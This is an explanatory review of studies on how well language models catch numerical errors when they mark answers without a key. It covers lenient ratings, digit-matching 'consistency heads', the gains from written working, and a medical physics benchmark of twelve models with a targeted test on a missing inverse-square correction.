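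The unit changes were correct conversions, such as 240 minutes to 14,400 seconds, and some questions did not specify a unit, so a few of the "wrong" final answers were arguably right. But Aravindan and Kejriwal noticed that models often rechecked the working after a wrong sum, yet frequently carried a changed unit through to the final answer without comment.

None of these studies ranks the kinds of numerical change by how often a blind checker misses them. In Zhang's results, tenfold and unit errors were among the easiest to catch, but the checker had a source to compare against. A blind checker probably misses a change most often when it agrees with everything else on the page.

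### Could the checkers simply be generous?

A model might also accept wrong answers because it gives high marks to almost everything, whatever the format. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, asked 12 models to rate responses one at a time without a reference. They used 5,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The preferred responses nearly always received high ratings, often above 8 on a ten-point scale. The rejected ones scored only slightly lower, and some models, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave them an average of 7 to 8. Qwen gave both responses the same rating in about 44% of the pairs.

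A rejected response is only the less popular of two, so it may deserve a 7. Girrbach and colleagues' explanation is that most responses seem good in isolation, and a model without a reference defaults to a generous rating. That explanation still applies to wrong answers.

*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found a stronger version of this with responses that were actually wrong. Models checked feedback on 366 faulty programs written by school students. They recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback, as one would expect of a checker that approves anything in which it sees no fault.

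*SLMJury* reports that 60% to 65% of the errors made by its best small checkers were wrong answers accepted as correct. This is weaker evidence that checkers are too lenient, because the share also depends on how many of the answers they checked were wrong.

A lenient checker may detect an error and still deduct little or nothing for it. In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), a solution to an electromagnetism problem contained a wrong substituted value. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a minor slip and gave 4 marks out of 5, while the human marker gave 1. Doddapaneni and colleagues also found explanations that mentioned the planted error but were paired with scores that did not reflect it. On a one-mark question graded in whole marks, like the 13 in the physics study, a checker cannot deduct part of a mark, so if it treats the error as minor, it has to give full marks.

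Generosity could therefore explain over-crediting even if format had no effect. It does not explain why all five models gave nine correct answers a zero, or why they accepted those 13 wrong answers and not the many others. Generosity may have made the models more likely to accept any answer, while something else, such as appearance or a shared assumption, determined which wrong answers they accepted.

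### Has anyone tested notation and units on their own?

No published experiment seems to have had a model mark right and wrong numerical answers blind while varying only the use of scientific notation or only the presence of a unit. The format experiments change headings, layout and LaTeX together, mostly in longer texts.

Zhang came closest to testing this in checkers, by rewriting correct values in other forms while leaving the source sentence visible. A small model that Zhang had trained for the task accepted only 36.5% of correct values after a conversion such as 95 °C to 368.15 K, usually because it classified the new number as an error of scale. It accepted 68% of 25 values rewritten into or out of scientific notation. DeepSeek V4-Flash, a far larger model, accepted 83.4% of the converted values. In these tests, an unfamiliar form made the checkers more likely to reject right answers.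 The tests did not include wrong answers that a change of notation could have made more likely to be accepted.

Atta-Duncan (2026), in *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, varied notation and units separately, but tested models on solving problems rather than checking answers. When the question gave 8230 as 8.23 × 10³, two versions of Qwen3.5-9B lost 10 and 11 points of accuracy, and three other systems lost at most 1.5. Converting the units in the question cut Mistral Small 4's accuracy from 98.0% to 69.9%, and 265 of its wrong answers were off by an exact power of ten.

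Small models can struggle even to tell which of two numbers is larger when they are written in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), the best of several small open models picked the larger number 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 was right more than 92% of the time.

Scientific notation could affect a checker by making a number look more professional or by making it harder to read. A good experiment has to tell these two effects apart.

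### An experiment that would decide it

The experiment would test every combination of three features of a short answer: a right or wrong value, scientific or plain notation, and a unit or no unit. For the stretched steel wire in the earlier example, the right value could appear as 0.0012, 0.0012 m, 1.2 × 10⁻³ or 1.2 × 10⁻³ m. A wrong value would appear in the same four forms. A model would mark each version blind, in a separate conversation, and return only a mark, as in the physics study.

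The question should ask for the answer in metres, and the prompt should tell the model not to deduct marks for a missing unit. Otherwise the model could be right to give "0.0012" a zero. Both notations should show the same number of significant figures. The wrong values should be believable, so that the model can't reject them on size alone. For example, they could fall inside the range that Nusrat's no-calculation checker would accept.

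There should be two kinds of wrong value. One kind comes from a typical mistake, as 0.012 m comes from converting the wire's area wrongly. The other is an arbitrary number, such as 0.0047 m, that no obvious mistake produces. A checker that makes the same mistake would accept the first kind and reject the second.

Each explanation then predicts a different pattern. The acceptance rates below are invented, and each row assumes that only one explanation applies. The first figure in each cell is the rate for answers in scientific notation with a unit, and the second is the rate for answers in plain notation without one.

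| Explanation | Right value | Typical mistake | Arbitrary wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface plausibility | 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% | 90% / 60% |
| General generosity | 98% / 98% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Shared error | 70% / 70% | 25% / 25% | 0% / 0% |
| Difficulty reading the notation | 85% / 95% | 15% / 5% | 15% / 5% |

If the checker is swayed by appearance, it should accept more values, right and wrong, when they are written in scientific notation with units. If it is generous, it should accept more wrong values, by the same amount in every format. If it shares the error behind the wrong answer, acceptance should depend heavily on the kind of wrong value and not on the format. If it has trouble reading the notation, it should reject more right values and accept more wrong ones.

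Real checkers will probably mix these patterns, so the experiment would need enough questions to measure each one. Detecting a difference between 50% and 40% acceptance takes about 390 answers in each format by the usual statistical standards, or fewer when the same questions appear in both. Recording the probability the model assigns to each mark, where the developer makes this available, would also help. Girrbach and colleagues found that such probabilities often distinguish better from worse responses when the ratings are tied. On a one-mark question, these probabilities could show that adding a unit had raised the model's confidence in a wrong answer from 55% to 80%, even though the mark was 1 both times.

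## Does the model do the calculation when it checks?

The five models in the physics study returned only a mark. They may still have done the calculation, because a language model can do some arithmetic without writing it down. How much it can do depends on the kind of calculation, and a model that has the right result does not always use it to check an answer.

### Why a mark on its own leaves little room for a calculation

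A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. To choose each token, it passes the text through a series of layers, each of which processes the output of the one before. The number of layers is the same whether the next token is easy or hard to work out, so a long calculation may need more steps than the layers can perform.

Take 47 × 86. On paper, most people would need three steps:

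47 × 80 = 3,760
47 × 6 = 282
3,760 + 282 = 4,042

Suppose a student writes 4,142. A checker that has to give its mark immediately must do all three steps and compare the result with the student's number within its layers. Checking only the last digit or the rough size won't expose this error, because 7 × 6 does end in 2 and the answer is about the right size. Only the hundreds digit is wrong, and finding that out takes most of the calculation.

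A model that can write before it gives its mark can take the steps one at a time. Once it has written "3,760", it can read that number back when it works out what comes next. It can then use all of its layers for each step. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought.

Even a bare mark takes more than one pass through the layers. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that a model makes one pass for each token it writes, in sequence. In the physics study, the model had to write a fixed label, "awarded_marks", before the mark. But the label is the same for every answer, so the model cannot use it to record 3,760. A model can also start calculating while it reads the question.

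### How much can a model calculate without writing?

*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared models that write long reasoning with models that write little or none. Nearly all the models compared and sorted numbers perfectly, and both groups were very good at adding and averaging. On multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations, no model without reasoning scored above 60% on a measure of how close its results were to the correct answers. The reasoning models did better, but used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation.

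Physics questions mostly need multiplication and division. The force on the bottom of the swimming pool is a product of several numbers, and the mass of evaporated water is a quotient. A checker needs only a rough result to reject an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten, but it needs a more precise one to tell 2.76 kg from 2.59 kg. Models released since these tests may also be able to do more arithmetic without writing out the steps.

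A model can give a wrong answer even when its internal activity contains the information needed to catch the error. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, which are small programs that read a value from a model's internal activity. When the model added three-digit numbers, the probes could recover the correct sum whether or not the model's answer was correct. Another set of probes predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether the answer was right.

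### Comparing digits instead of redoing the sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, looked for the same problem in models that check someone else's arithmetic. They studied four small models from 2024: Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3 Mini, and two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, one specialized in maths. Each model read a short word problem with a worked solution, then completed a sentence calling the solution valid or invalid.

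Bertolazzi and colleagues took correct solutions to simple arithmetic problems and put an error in either the sum or the final answer. For example, one solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They changed either the sum to "5 + 8 = 16" or the final answer to 16, and left the other part unchanged.

The researchers used activation patching to find the parts of the model that detect these errors. This takes three runs. The model first reads a faulty solution, and the researchers save its internal values. It then reads the correct version. Finally, it reads the correct version again, but with one of the saved values copied in. If this moves the verdict from "valid" towards "invalid", the part of the model that the value came from helps to detect the error.

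Testing every connection in this way would take too long, so Bertolazzi and colleagues used a faster approximation that estimates every connection's effect at once. They ranked the connections by effect and added them, strongest first, until the selected connections alone reproduced the model's preference between the two verdicts to within 1%. This took between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total. Researchers call such a set a circuit.

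They repeated the search for eight wordings of the problem and kept the connections that recurred. In the ordinary version of Qwen, 53 connections were enough to detect a wrong final answer, and 49 of these also belonged to the larger circuit for detecting a wrong sum. The model therefore seems to detect both kinds of error in much the same way.

The circuits contain attention heads, the parts of a model that bring in information from earlier in the text. One head in Qwen's layer 12 responds strongly when a digit of the final answer matches the corresponding digit of the sum. If the sum gives 16 and the final answer is 13, it responds to the two 1s but not to the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 16, or both are 13, it responds to both digits. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these consistency heads and found some in all four models.

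Matching digits do not make a sum correct. The study used only addition, but an invented multiplication shows the difference:

| Solution | Verdict from comparing the two results | Verdict from recalculating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 = 15, so the answer is 15 | Valid | Valid |
| 5 × 3 = 15, so the answer is 16 | Invalid | Invalid |
| 5 × 3 = 16, so the answer is 15 | Invalid | Invalid |
| 5 × 3 = 16, so the answer is 16 | Valid | Invalid |

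You can see that "5 × 3 = 16, so the answer is 15" contradicts itself without doing any multiplication. If the solution instead says "5 × 3 = 16, so the answer is 16", it is consistent, and you have to work out 5 × 3 to find the error.

If the models relied on comparing digits, they should miss consistent errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this with solutions that repeat the same wrong number, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." They showed each model pairs of solutions, one faulty and one correct, and counted a pair only if the model judged both correctly.

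| Model | Pairs judged correctly when only the sum was wrong | Pairs judged correctly when the sum and the answer had the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88% | 12% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 41% |

Tossing a coin for each verdict would get 25% of the pairs right, so three of the models did worse than chance on consistent errors. The maths version of Qwen was the best of the four when the solution contradicted itself, but the worst on consistent errors. Yet all four models gave the correct sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves.

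Bertolazzi and colleagues patched the consistency heads of four models as they read solutions with a consistent error, copying in the heads' activity from solutions that contradicted themselves. All four models then detected far more of the consistent errors. This took six of the 336 heads in the ordinary Qwen and only two heads in the maths version.

This shows that a few heads can determine the verdict, but it probably exaggerates their normal influence, because the researchers also multiplied the copied values by more than three. The patched model also had not computed that 5 + 8 is 13. It reached the right verdict by treating two matching numbers as if they differed.

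### The sum comes too late for the check

Bertolazzi and colleagues use the order of the layers to explain why the models could do the sum but did not use it. The circuit that calculates the sum lies mostly in the higher layers, while the digit comparison happens in the middle or lower ones. In the ordinary Qwen, the consistency heads they patched are in layers 12 and 13 of 28. A probe could read the correct sum only from higher layers. Information passes only upwards through the layers, so the sum is calculated too late for the comparison to use it.

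To test this explanation, the researchers took the model's internal state at layer 22, where the sum was available, and added it to layer 1 at the next digit. The ordinary Qwen's accuracy on consistent errors rose by about 81 percentage points, while its accuracy on self-contradictory solutions fell only slightly. The maths version and Phi-3 also improved significantly, but Llama did not.

Phi-3 fits the explanation in another way. It was the only model whose middle layers already held much information about the correct sum, and it was also the best at catching consistent errors. With only four models, this could be a coincidence.

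Writing the sum down should have much the same effect as carrying it back to layer 1, because a number the model has written is part of the text, which enters at the first layer and is available to every layer after it. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test this, but their result gives a specific reason to expect written working to help even with sums the model can do without it.

A checker that only compared the numbers within a real answer would catch copying slips but miss most other mistakes. A student who miscalculates a value normally carries it through to the final line, so the numbers still match.

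### Do larger models check in the same way?

Nobody seems to have repeated this study on models as large as the five that marked physics answers. A larger model might finish an easy sum in time to use the result but have the same difficulty with a harder one.

Circuits in general also call for caution. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its successes. In one task, which was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, circuits for GPT-2 small, an old and very small model, gave the same answer as the full model on at least 97% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong.

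They did not test the circuits from *The Validation Gap*, but the concern applies to those circuits too, because Bertolazzi and colleagues identified them using only solutions that the models had judged correctly. The main finding, that the models fail on consistent errors, does not depend on the circuits because it comes from the models' verdicts.

For models that write out their reasoning, the closest evidence comes from *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025), which reports that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop a model trained on a single task from verifying its own work. A general reasoning model from the DeepSeek-R1 family had similar components. However, the single-task model could verify its work against information in the text. The paper distinguishes this from verification that relies on general knowledge, and leaves open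 where in a model the second kind would happen. A blind physics marker often needs general knowledge, such as that absolute pressure includes the atmosphere.

The simplest way to study larger models would be to repeat the test without examining their internals. Each model would be given the same multiplication with a consistent error and with a contradictory one, and would judge each version in one word. A model that caught the contradictory errors but missed the consistent ones would probably be comparing numbers rather than recalculating. Making the multiplication harder would show when a model stops recalculating.

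### What changes when the checker writes out its working?

The Durham researchers tried this with one of their five markers, DeepSeek-V3.2. In a pilot on all 1,151 school and textbook questions, Yeadon and colleagues told it to reason step by step before returning its mark. They also tested DeepSeek-Reasoner, a separate model that generates its own reasoning first, with the original prompt. The fractional errors under blind marking were:

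| Method | Fractional error |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, mark only | 0.185 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, written steps and then the mark | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.103 |
| Human markers against their majority | 0.051 |

Written steps cut DeepSeek-V3.2's error by 42% and closed a little over half of the gap to the human markers. Random variation would produce a much smaller change. When Yeadon and colleagues raised the model's temperature, which makes its output more random, the error stayed between 0.185 and 0.197. DeepSeek-V3.2 had been the least accurate of the five models. With written steps, its error was lower than that of every other model except Gemini 3 Pro, though the others had only been allowed to return a mark.

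So the mark-only format holds this model back, as Yeadon and colleagues expected. They think the steps help the model catch numerical errors it would otherwise overlook.

That is plausible, but the pilot reports only an average over all the questions, and the average could have fallen for other reasons. Written steps might also help a model divide the marks on a longer question or recognize a correct explanation in unfamiliar words. Separate figures for over-crediting and under-crediting on one-mark calculations would show how much of the gain came from better arithmetic.

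The pilot also does not report what happened to the 13 wrong answers that all five models had accepted. A fall of 0.077 across 1,151 questions is equivalent to correcting the marks on about 89 one-mark questions. Correcting all 13 would therefore explain only about a seventh of the improvement, and the same improvement was possible with none of them corrected. On the pool question, a model that left out the air would still arrive at 4,198,320 N after writing out its working, and would award the mark.

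The pilot covers a single model family, but comparisons on other models have had similar results, at least for maths. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning stage. Reasoning made them about 10 percentage points more accurate and less than doubled the computation. Giving the non-reasoning versions worked examples or marking criteria generally did not make them as accurate.

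*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison, in which Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters chose the better of two responses. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding. On questions of knowledge and safety it helped little and sometimes made the choices worse, in some cases because the model considered irrelevant things. We would expect this pattern if the benefit comes from working things out, since extra steps do not supply a fact the model does not know.

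The version without reasoning still had to give a short explanation before its choice, so in maths a brief comment on the answers did not help as much as a full calculation. The larger models had less to gain from reasoning because they already chose well without it. Even the largest of them is small by current standards, and a leading model could gain even less on easy questions.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) included some larger models and asked them for only a verdict. On easy comparisons, most models were less consistent when they answered without first writing an explanation. Results on hard comparisons varied more. Qwen3-30B became much less stable, while DeepSeek-V3, an earlier relative of the model in the Durham pilot, held steady or improved slightly.

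This result is compatible with the pilot, where written steps helped DeepSeek a great deal. The pilot measured whether a model's judgments agreed with those of human markers. That study measured whether the judgments agreed with one another, which they can do even if the model makes the same mistake every time.

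## How well do current models catch numerical errors without a key?

The Durham pilot did not show how many wrong numbers DeepSeek-V3.2 caught. In October 2026, Nusrat measured this for twelve other models with MedPhysBench, in which a model judges whether a colleague solved a medical physics problem correctly. The strongest models caught nearly every error. In a follow-up test on a single missing correction, four of six models, including one of the strongest, accepted some of the faulty calculations, and those four failed in different ways.

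### A colleague's calculation, with or without the working

Medical physicists calculate, among other things, how much radiation a machine must deliver to a patient and how thick the concrete around the machine must be. MedPhysBench generates such problems by computer program. The program picks realistic values for a case and works out the answer with the formulas of the professional protocol, so no person or model has to mark anything. Each case can then become three separate tasks:

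- In a calculation, the model solves the problem itself.
- In a worksheet check, the model sees the problem and a colleague's full working, with every formula, substitution and result.
- In a result check, the model sees the problem and only the colleague's final number.

The calculations cover ten types of problem, and the checks cover five of them. Half of the worksheets and results are correct. Each of the others contains one planted error, either a mistake a physicist could make with that formula or an arithmetic slip. The error carries through the later steps, as it would on a real worksheet, and moves the final number outside the tolerance band.

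Twelve models took the test without an answer key or tools such as code execution, but they could write out their working before giving a verdict. The prompts stated the tolerance and supplied all the information needed except some formulas and conventions that a physicist should know.

The result check most closely resembles the 13 cases in the Durham study where all five models accepted a wrong answer, because the model is given little more than a number with a suitable unit.

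### What the twelve models caught

The table gives the share of problems each model solved, followed by its detection and false-alarm rates in each kind of check, all in percent.

| Model | Problems solved | Worksheet: detection / false alarms | Result only: detection / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0 | 100 / 1 | 97 / 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7 | 99 / 0 | 97 / 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 99.5 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 2 |
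| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99 / 1 | 99 / 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.0 | 100 / 0 | 97 / 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.7 | 99 / 2 | 99 / 11 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.5 | 90 / 3 | 95 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.0 | 95 / 42 | 92 / 36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.7 | 83 / 5 | 97 / 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.8 | 96 / 67 | 90 / 85 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 76.5 | 82 / 5 | 96 / 39 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.3 | 69 / 61 | 95 / 71 |

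The top five models detected at least 96.7% of the planted errors in both formats, with false alarm rates of at most 4%. Fable's 90.0% solve rate is misleading because its provider's safety filter blocked some problems and other responses broke off early. It solved 98.5% of the problems it finished.

Most of the top five models' misses in result checks came from a flaw in the test. Seven planted errors gave the value of a different quantity, such as the total for a whole course of treatment instead of one session, and the prompt did not say which quantity the colleague was reporting. Without those items, each of the five models detected at least 99.3% of the errors.

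This performance is less impressive if the errors were easy to spot. Nusrat's checker, which does no calculation and flags only results of an unusual size, caught 37% of them with 5% false alarms. It did this well because most of the planted errors were large, with 85% changing the result by at least 5% and 55% changing it by more than 20%.

Still, 37% is far below 97%. A bare result has no working or layout to judge, and right and wrong results look alike, so the top five models must have caught most of the errors by calculating. Two of the others, Gemma and Mistral, did worse than the no-calculation checker, which tests only whether a result is a believable size. The checker has a Youden's J of about 0.32, while Gemma's was 0.24 and Mistral's was 0.05 when they saw only the result.

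Yeadon and colleagues said the 13 accepted answers often contained a factor-of-ten error or a missing unit conversion. MedPhysBench includes 14 unit slips, and ten of the twelve models caught every one they saw, in both formats. The other two models missed four between them. Such errors are therefore not hard for a model to catch when it has room to calculate. Written working may not be the reason, though, because these models are also newer than Durham's and the prompts asked them to look for an error.

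Small errors are harder to catch. GPT-6 Luna caught 93% of the worksheet errors that changed the result by more than 20%, but only 64% of those that changed it by less than 5%. Only 22 of the planted errors were that small, so the 64% figure is rough.

*Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found a similar effect in solutions to maths problems. Qwen3.6 accepted 71% of planted final answers that were within 1% of the correct one, but only 26% of those that were more than double the correct value. DeepSeek V4-Flash accepted 34% and 9%, respectively. A model that solved the problem and compared the two numbers exactly would reject both kinds equally often, so these models were probably relying partly on whether the answer was roughly the right size.

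### Why weaker models reject correct results

When the seven weaker models in MedPhysBench, those outside the top five, saw only the result, each caught at least 90% of the errors but also rejected between 11% and 85% of the correct results. This under-crediting is the opposite of what happened with the 13 physics answers.

Chen and colleagues' model of recomputation predicts such a pattern, because a checker that recomputes a problem will reject a correct answer when its own result is wrong.

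Nusrat tested this by simulating a checker that compares the colleague's result with the model's own answer to the same problem and rejects any mismatch. For five of the seven models, the simulated false-alarm rate was within 2.7 percentage points of the real one. For gpt-oss-20b, for example, the simulated rate was 36.0% and the real rate was 38.7%. These models were probably recomputing, and their false alarms came from their own mistakes.

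DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 36% of the correct results and Mistral Large 3 rejected 85%, but their own mistakes would account for false-alarm rates of only about 20%. Both also rejected many correct worksheets. They seem to have been too ready to find fault when the prompt asked them to check something.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) also found that checkers reject more correct answers when problems are harder, but that difficulty has no consistent effect on how many wrong answers they catch. In 39.1% of the false rejections on the hardest problems, the checker had made a mistake in its own solution.

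Some models flagged fewer answers as wrong when they saw the colleague's worksheet. The false-alarm rate of gpt-oss-20b fell from 39% to 5%, but its detection rate also fell, from 96% to 82%. Excluding the seven flawed items, GPT-6 Luna caught 98.6% of the errors when it saw only the result and 89.5% when it saw the worksheet. Even GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted two worksheets that used the wrong reference temperature, which put the result off by 0.68%, but rejected the same two calculations when they saw only the final number. A model that sees the worksheet can follow its steps instead of doing an independent calculation.

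### How many alarms would be real?

Half of the calculations in the test were wrong, a much higher error rate than would be acceptable in a hospital. Suppose instead that a hospital checks 10,000 results and 1% are wrong, which gives 100 errors and 9,900 correct results. GPT-6 Luna, which detects 95% of errors and wrongly flags 12% of correct results, would catch 95 of the errors and raise 1,188 false alarms. Only about 7% of its 1,283 alarms would be real.

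In general, if a share π of the results is wrong, the detection rate is s and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

The second term in the brackets dominates when errors are rare, so a small change in the false-alarm rate matters far more than a small change in detection:

| Model | Real errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
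| GPT-6 Luna | 95 | 1,188 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99 | 396 | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 198 | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is unreliable because GPT-6.1 Sol was tested on only 150 correct results. It raised no false alarms, but a model that wrongly flags 2% of correct results would still have about a 5% chance of raising none. Nusrat cautiously estimates that at least 28% of GPT-6.1 Sol's alarms would be real. All these figures also assume that a model behaves the same way when errors are rare as it did in the test.

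A false alarm can waste a physicist's time or, if the physicist accepts the model's correction, introduce an error into a correct calculation. Every time Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna or gpt-oss-120b rejected a correct result, the value it proposed instead was wrong.

### One missing correction

One of the many errors planted in the main test was unusually hard for models to catch. Of the ten models that saw only the result of the faulty calculation, three accepted it and a fourth gave no verdict. Nusrat therefore built a second test around this error alone.

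It concerns monitor units, the measure a radiotherapy machine uses for how much radiation to deliver. In these problems, physicists calibrate the machine with the surface of a water tank 100 cm from the source and measure the dose slightly below the surface. For one common beam the depth is 1.5 cm, so the measuring point is 101.5 cm from the source. The point they treat in the patient is 100 cm from the source. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so the patient receives more per monitor unit than the calibration figure suggests, by a factor of

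(101.5 / 100)² ≈ 1.030

In one of the benchmark's public examples, the correct setting is 307.7 monitor units. Leaving out the factor gives 317, which overdoses the patient by 3%. For other beams, the overdose reaches 6.5%. Like the swimming-pool answer that left out the air, 317 comes from correct arithmetic and looks as reasonable as the right answer.

Six models were asked to solve 20 cases of this kind and to check four versions of each: a faulty worksheet, a faulty result, a correct worksheet and a correct result. The table gives counts out of 20.

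| Model | Solved correctly | Faulty worksheets rejected | Faulty results rejected | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 17 | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

**Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the same error.** It left out the correction in all 20 of its own calculations, accepted all 20 faulty results and rejected 19 of the 20 correct ones, each time proposing the value without the correction. In Chen and colleagues' terms, its chance of solving the problem (c) was 0 and its chance of repeating the colleague's error (ρ) was 1, which predicts a J of −1. The measured value was −0.95. Recomputation failed even though the model did the calculation, and the model became confident in the wrong verdict.

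Sonnet's mistake is systematic. Some of its responses included the claim that this kind of treatment needs no inverse-square correction, which is true for machines calibrated at the treatment distance, but the problem describes a different calibration. More reasoning helped a little. On 20 similar problems in the main test, the model got one right at its default setting and six right at high reasoning effort, where the other 14 answers still omitted the correction.

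Sonnet behaved differently with worksheets, accepting all 20 that included the correction and 17 of the 20 that left it out. It seems to have followed the working in each worksheet. If it had been comparing each one with its own answer, it would have rejected the correct worksheets, as it had rejected the correct results.

GPT-6 Luna applied the correction in 17 of its own 20 calculations, yet accepted 16 of the 20 worksheets that omitted it. Most of these acceptances therefore cannot be explained by the model making the same mistake itself. Every number on a faulty worksheet follows from the formulas shown, so checking the steps one at a time reveals no error. To catch the omission, a model has to check whether any steps are missing.

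The main test supports this reading. In worksheets, Luna caught 47 of the 48 arithmetic and unit slips and 55 of the 58 wrong formulas or quantities, but only 33 of the 44 omitted factors. When given only the results, it caught all 44. The small models in Bertolazzi and colleagues' study similarly missed errors that left the text consistent with itself. In the targeted test, though, Luna also accepted 11 of the 20 faulty results, so the worksheets do not explain all of its misses.

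**Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes calculated less carefully when checking.** It solved all 20 problems and rejected all 20 faulty worksheets, but accepted 6 faulty results. It also rejected 6 correct results, and in 5 of those cases it proposed the value without the correction. Opus probably dropped the correction in about a quarter of its recomputations, whichever number it saw, since a tendency to agree with the colleague's number can't explain the rejections. It applied the correction every time it solved these 20 problems itself, but omitted it from one of its own calculations in the main test.

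These cases show that each kind of failure happens, but not how often. All 20 involve the same type of calculation, which Nusrat chose because models had already done poorly on it.

### Does a checker have to be able to solve the problem?

Luna and Opus show that a model can solve a problem and still fail to check an answer to it. It seems less common for a model to check answers well on problems it cannot solve. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected answers from six models to questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance, and had analysts label each answer correct or incorrect. Five of the models then marked the answers without a reference solution. They could reason in writing first, and the majority of five attempts decided the verdict.

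The researchers measured agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They then separated the questions that the checker had itself answered correctly from those it had got wrong:

| Checker | Agreement on questions it answered correctly | Agreement on questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.21 |
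| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.26 |

For three of these models, agreement with the analysts fell by more than half on the questions they could not answer, and for Phi 4 it fell almost to chance. Yi was an exception, but it agreed poorly with the analysts on both sets. These models date from 2024 and are weaker than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model would fail fewer questions, but this finding gives no reason to trust its verdicts on the ones it does fail. Krumdick and colleagues point out that a high average can hide the problem, because a checker that can answer most questions will do well overall.

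Some of the difference could arise because questions that a model gets wrong tend to be harder, and answers to hard questions may be difficult for anyone to mark. The MedPhysBench results have the same ambiguity. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 3% of correct results when it had solved the problem and 60% when it had not, while GPT-6 Luna rejected 5% and 58%. But the failures cluster in a few difficult types of calculation. When Nusrat compared problems of the same type and level, too few remained to show whether a model made solving and checking mistakes on the same problems.

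Some tasks are easier to check than to solve. Someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still confirm that a completed grid has no repeated digits. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models check answers more accurately on tasks they solve more accurately, but that Sudoku and some other tasks gave them an advantage in checking. Matrix multiplication doesn't give them this advantage. Many physics calculations don't either, because confirming a product of several numbers takes about as much work as finding it.

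*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. Three models wrote solutions to difficult maths problems and then verified their own steps. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly, which the paper presents as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But if 70% of the steps are correct, a model that approves every step also judges 70% of them correctly. This result doesn't show that the models could catch mistakes in work beyond their ability, only that they did better than they would have by approving every step.

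### Different models, the same mistakes

Different models sometimes make the same mistake, which makes a wrong answer from one more likely to be accepted by another. In the main MedPhysBench test, 18 wrong answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 match the value obtained by omitting the inverse-square correction, as do 11 from Mistral Large 3, 8 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 from gpt-oss-120b. These models come from four companies. A matching number does not prove that a model omitted the correction, but Nusrat confirmed that Sonnet did by reading its responses.

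Two capable models can also make the same arithmetic error. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 both gave a dose of 13.32 Gy on a problem where the right answer was 1.332 Gy, so both were off by a factor of ten. This is only one case, and the models come from the same developer.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the pattern on a much larger scale, in sets of 349 and 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they often chose the same answer. More accurate models were more alike in their errors, so choosing two strong models doesn't guarantee independent mistakes. Most of these data come from multiple-choice tests, where most errors fall on a few wrong options, so the overlap is probably smaller for numerical calculations.

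Evidence from open answers suggests that models rarely all agree on a wrong answer, but it does happen. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families were all wrong in the same way on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 maths questions. The paper classifies four of the six as real shared errors, all caused by a common convention or assumption. In one, every model gave the energy of a reaction as 1,900 kJ per mole, while the expected answer was 11.44 kJ per gram. The models calculated correctly but did not use the convention the question required. This error is more like the two published examples from the Durham study than like careless arithmetic.

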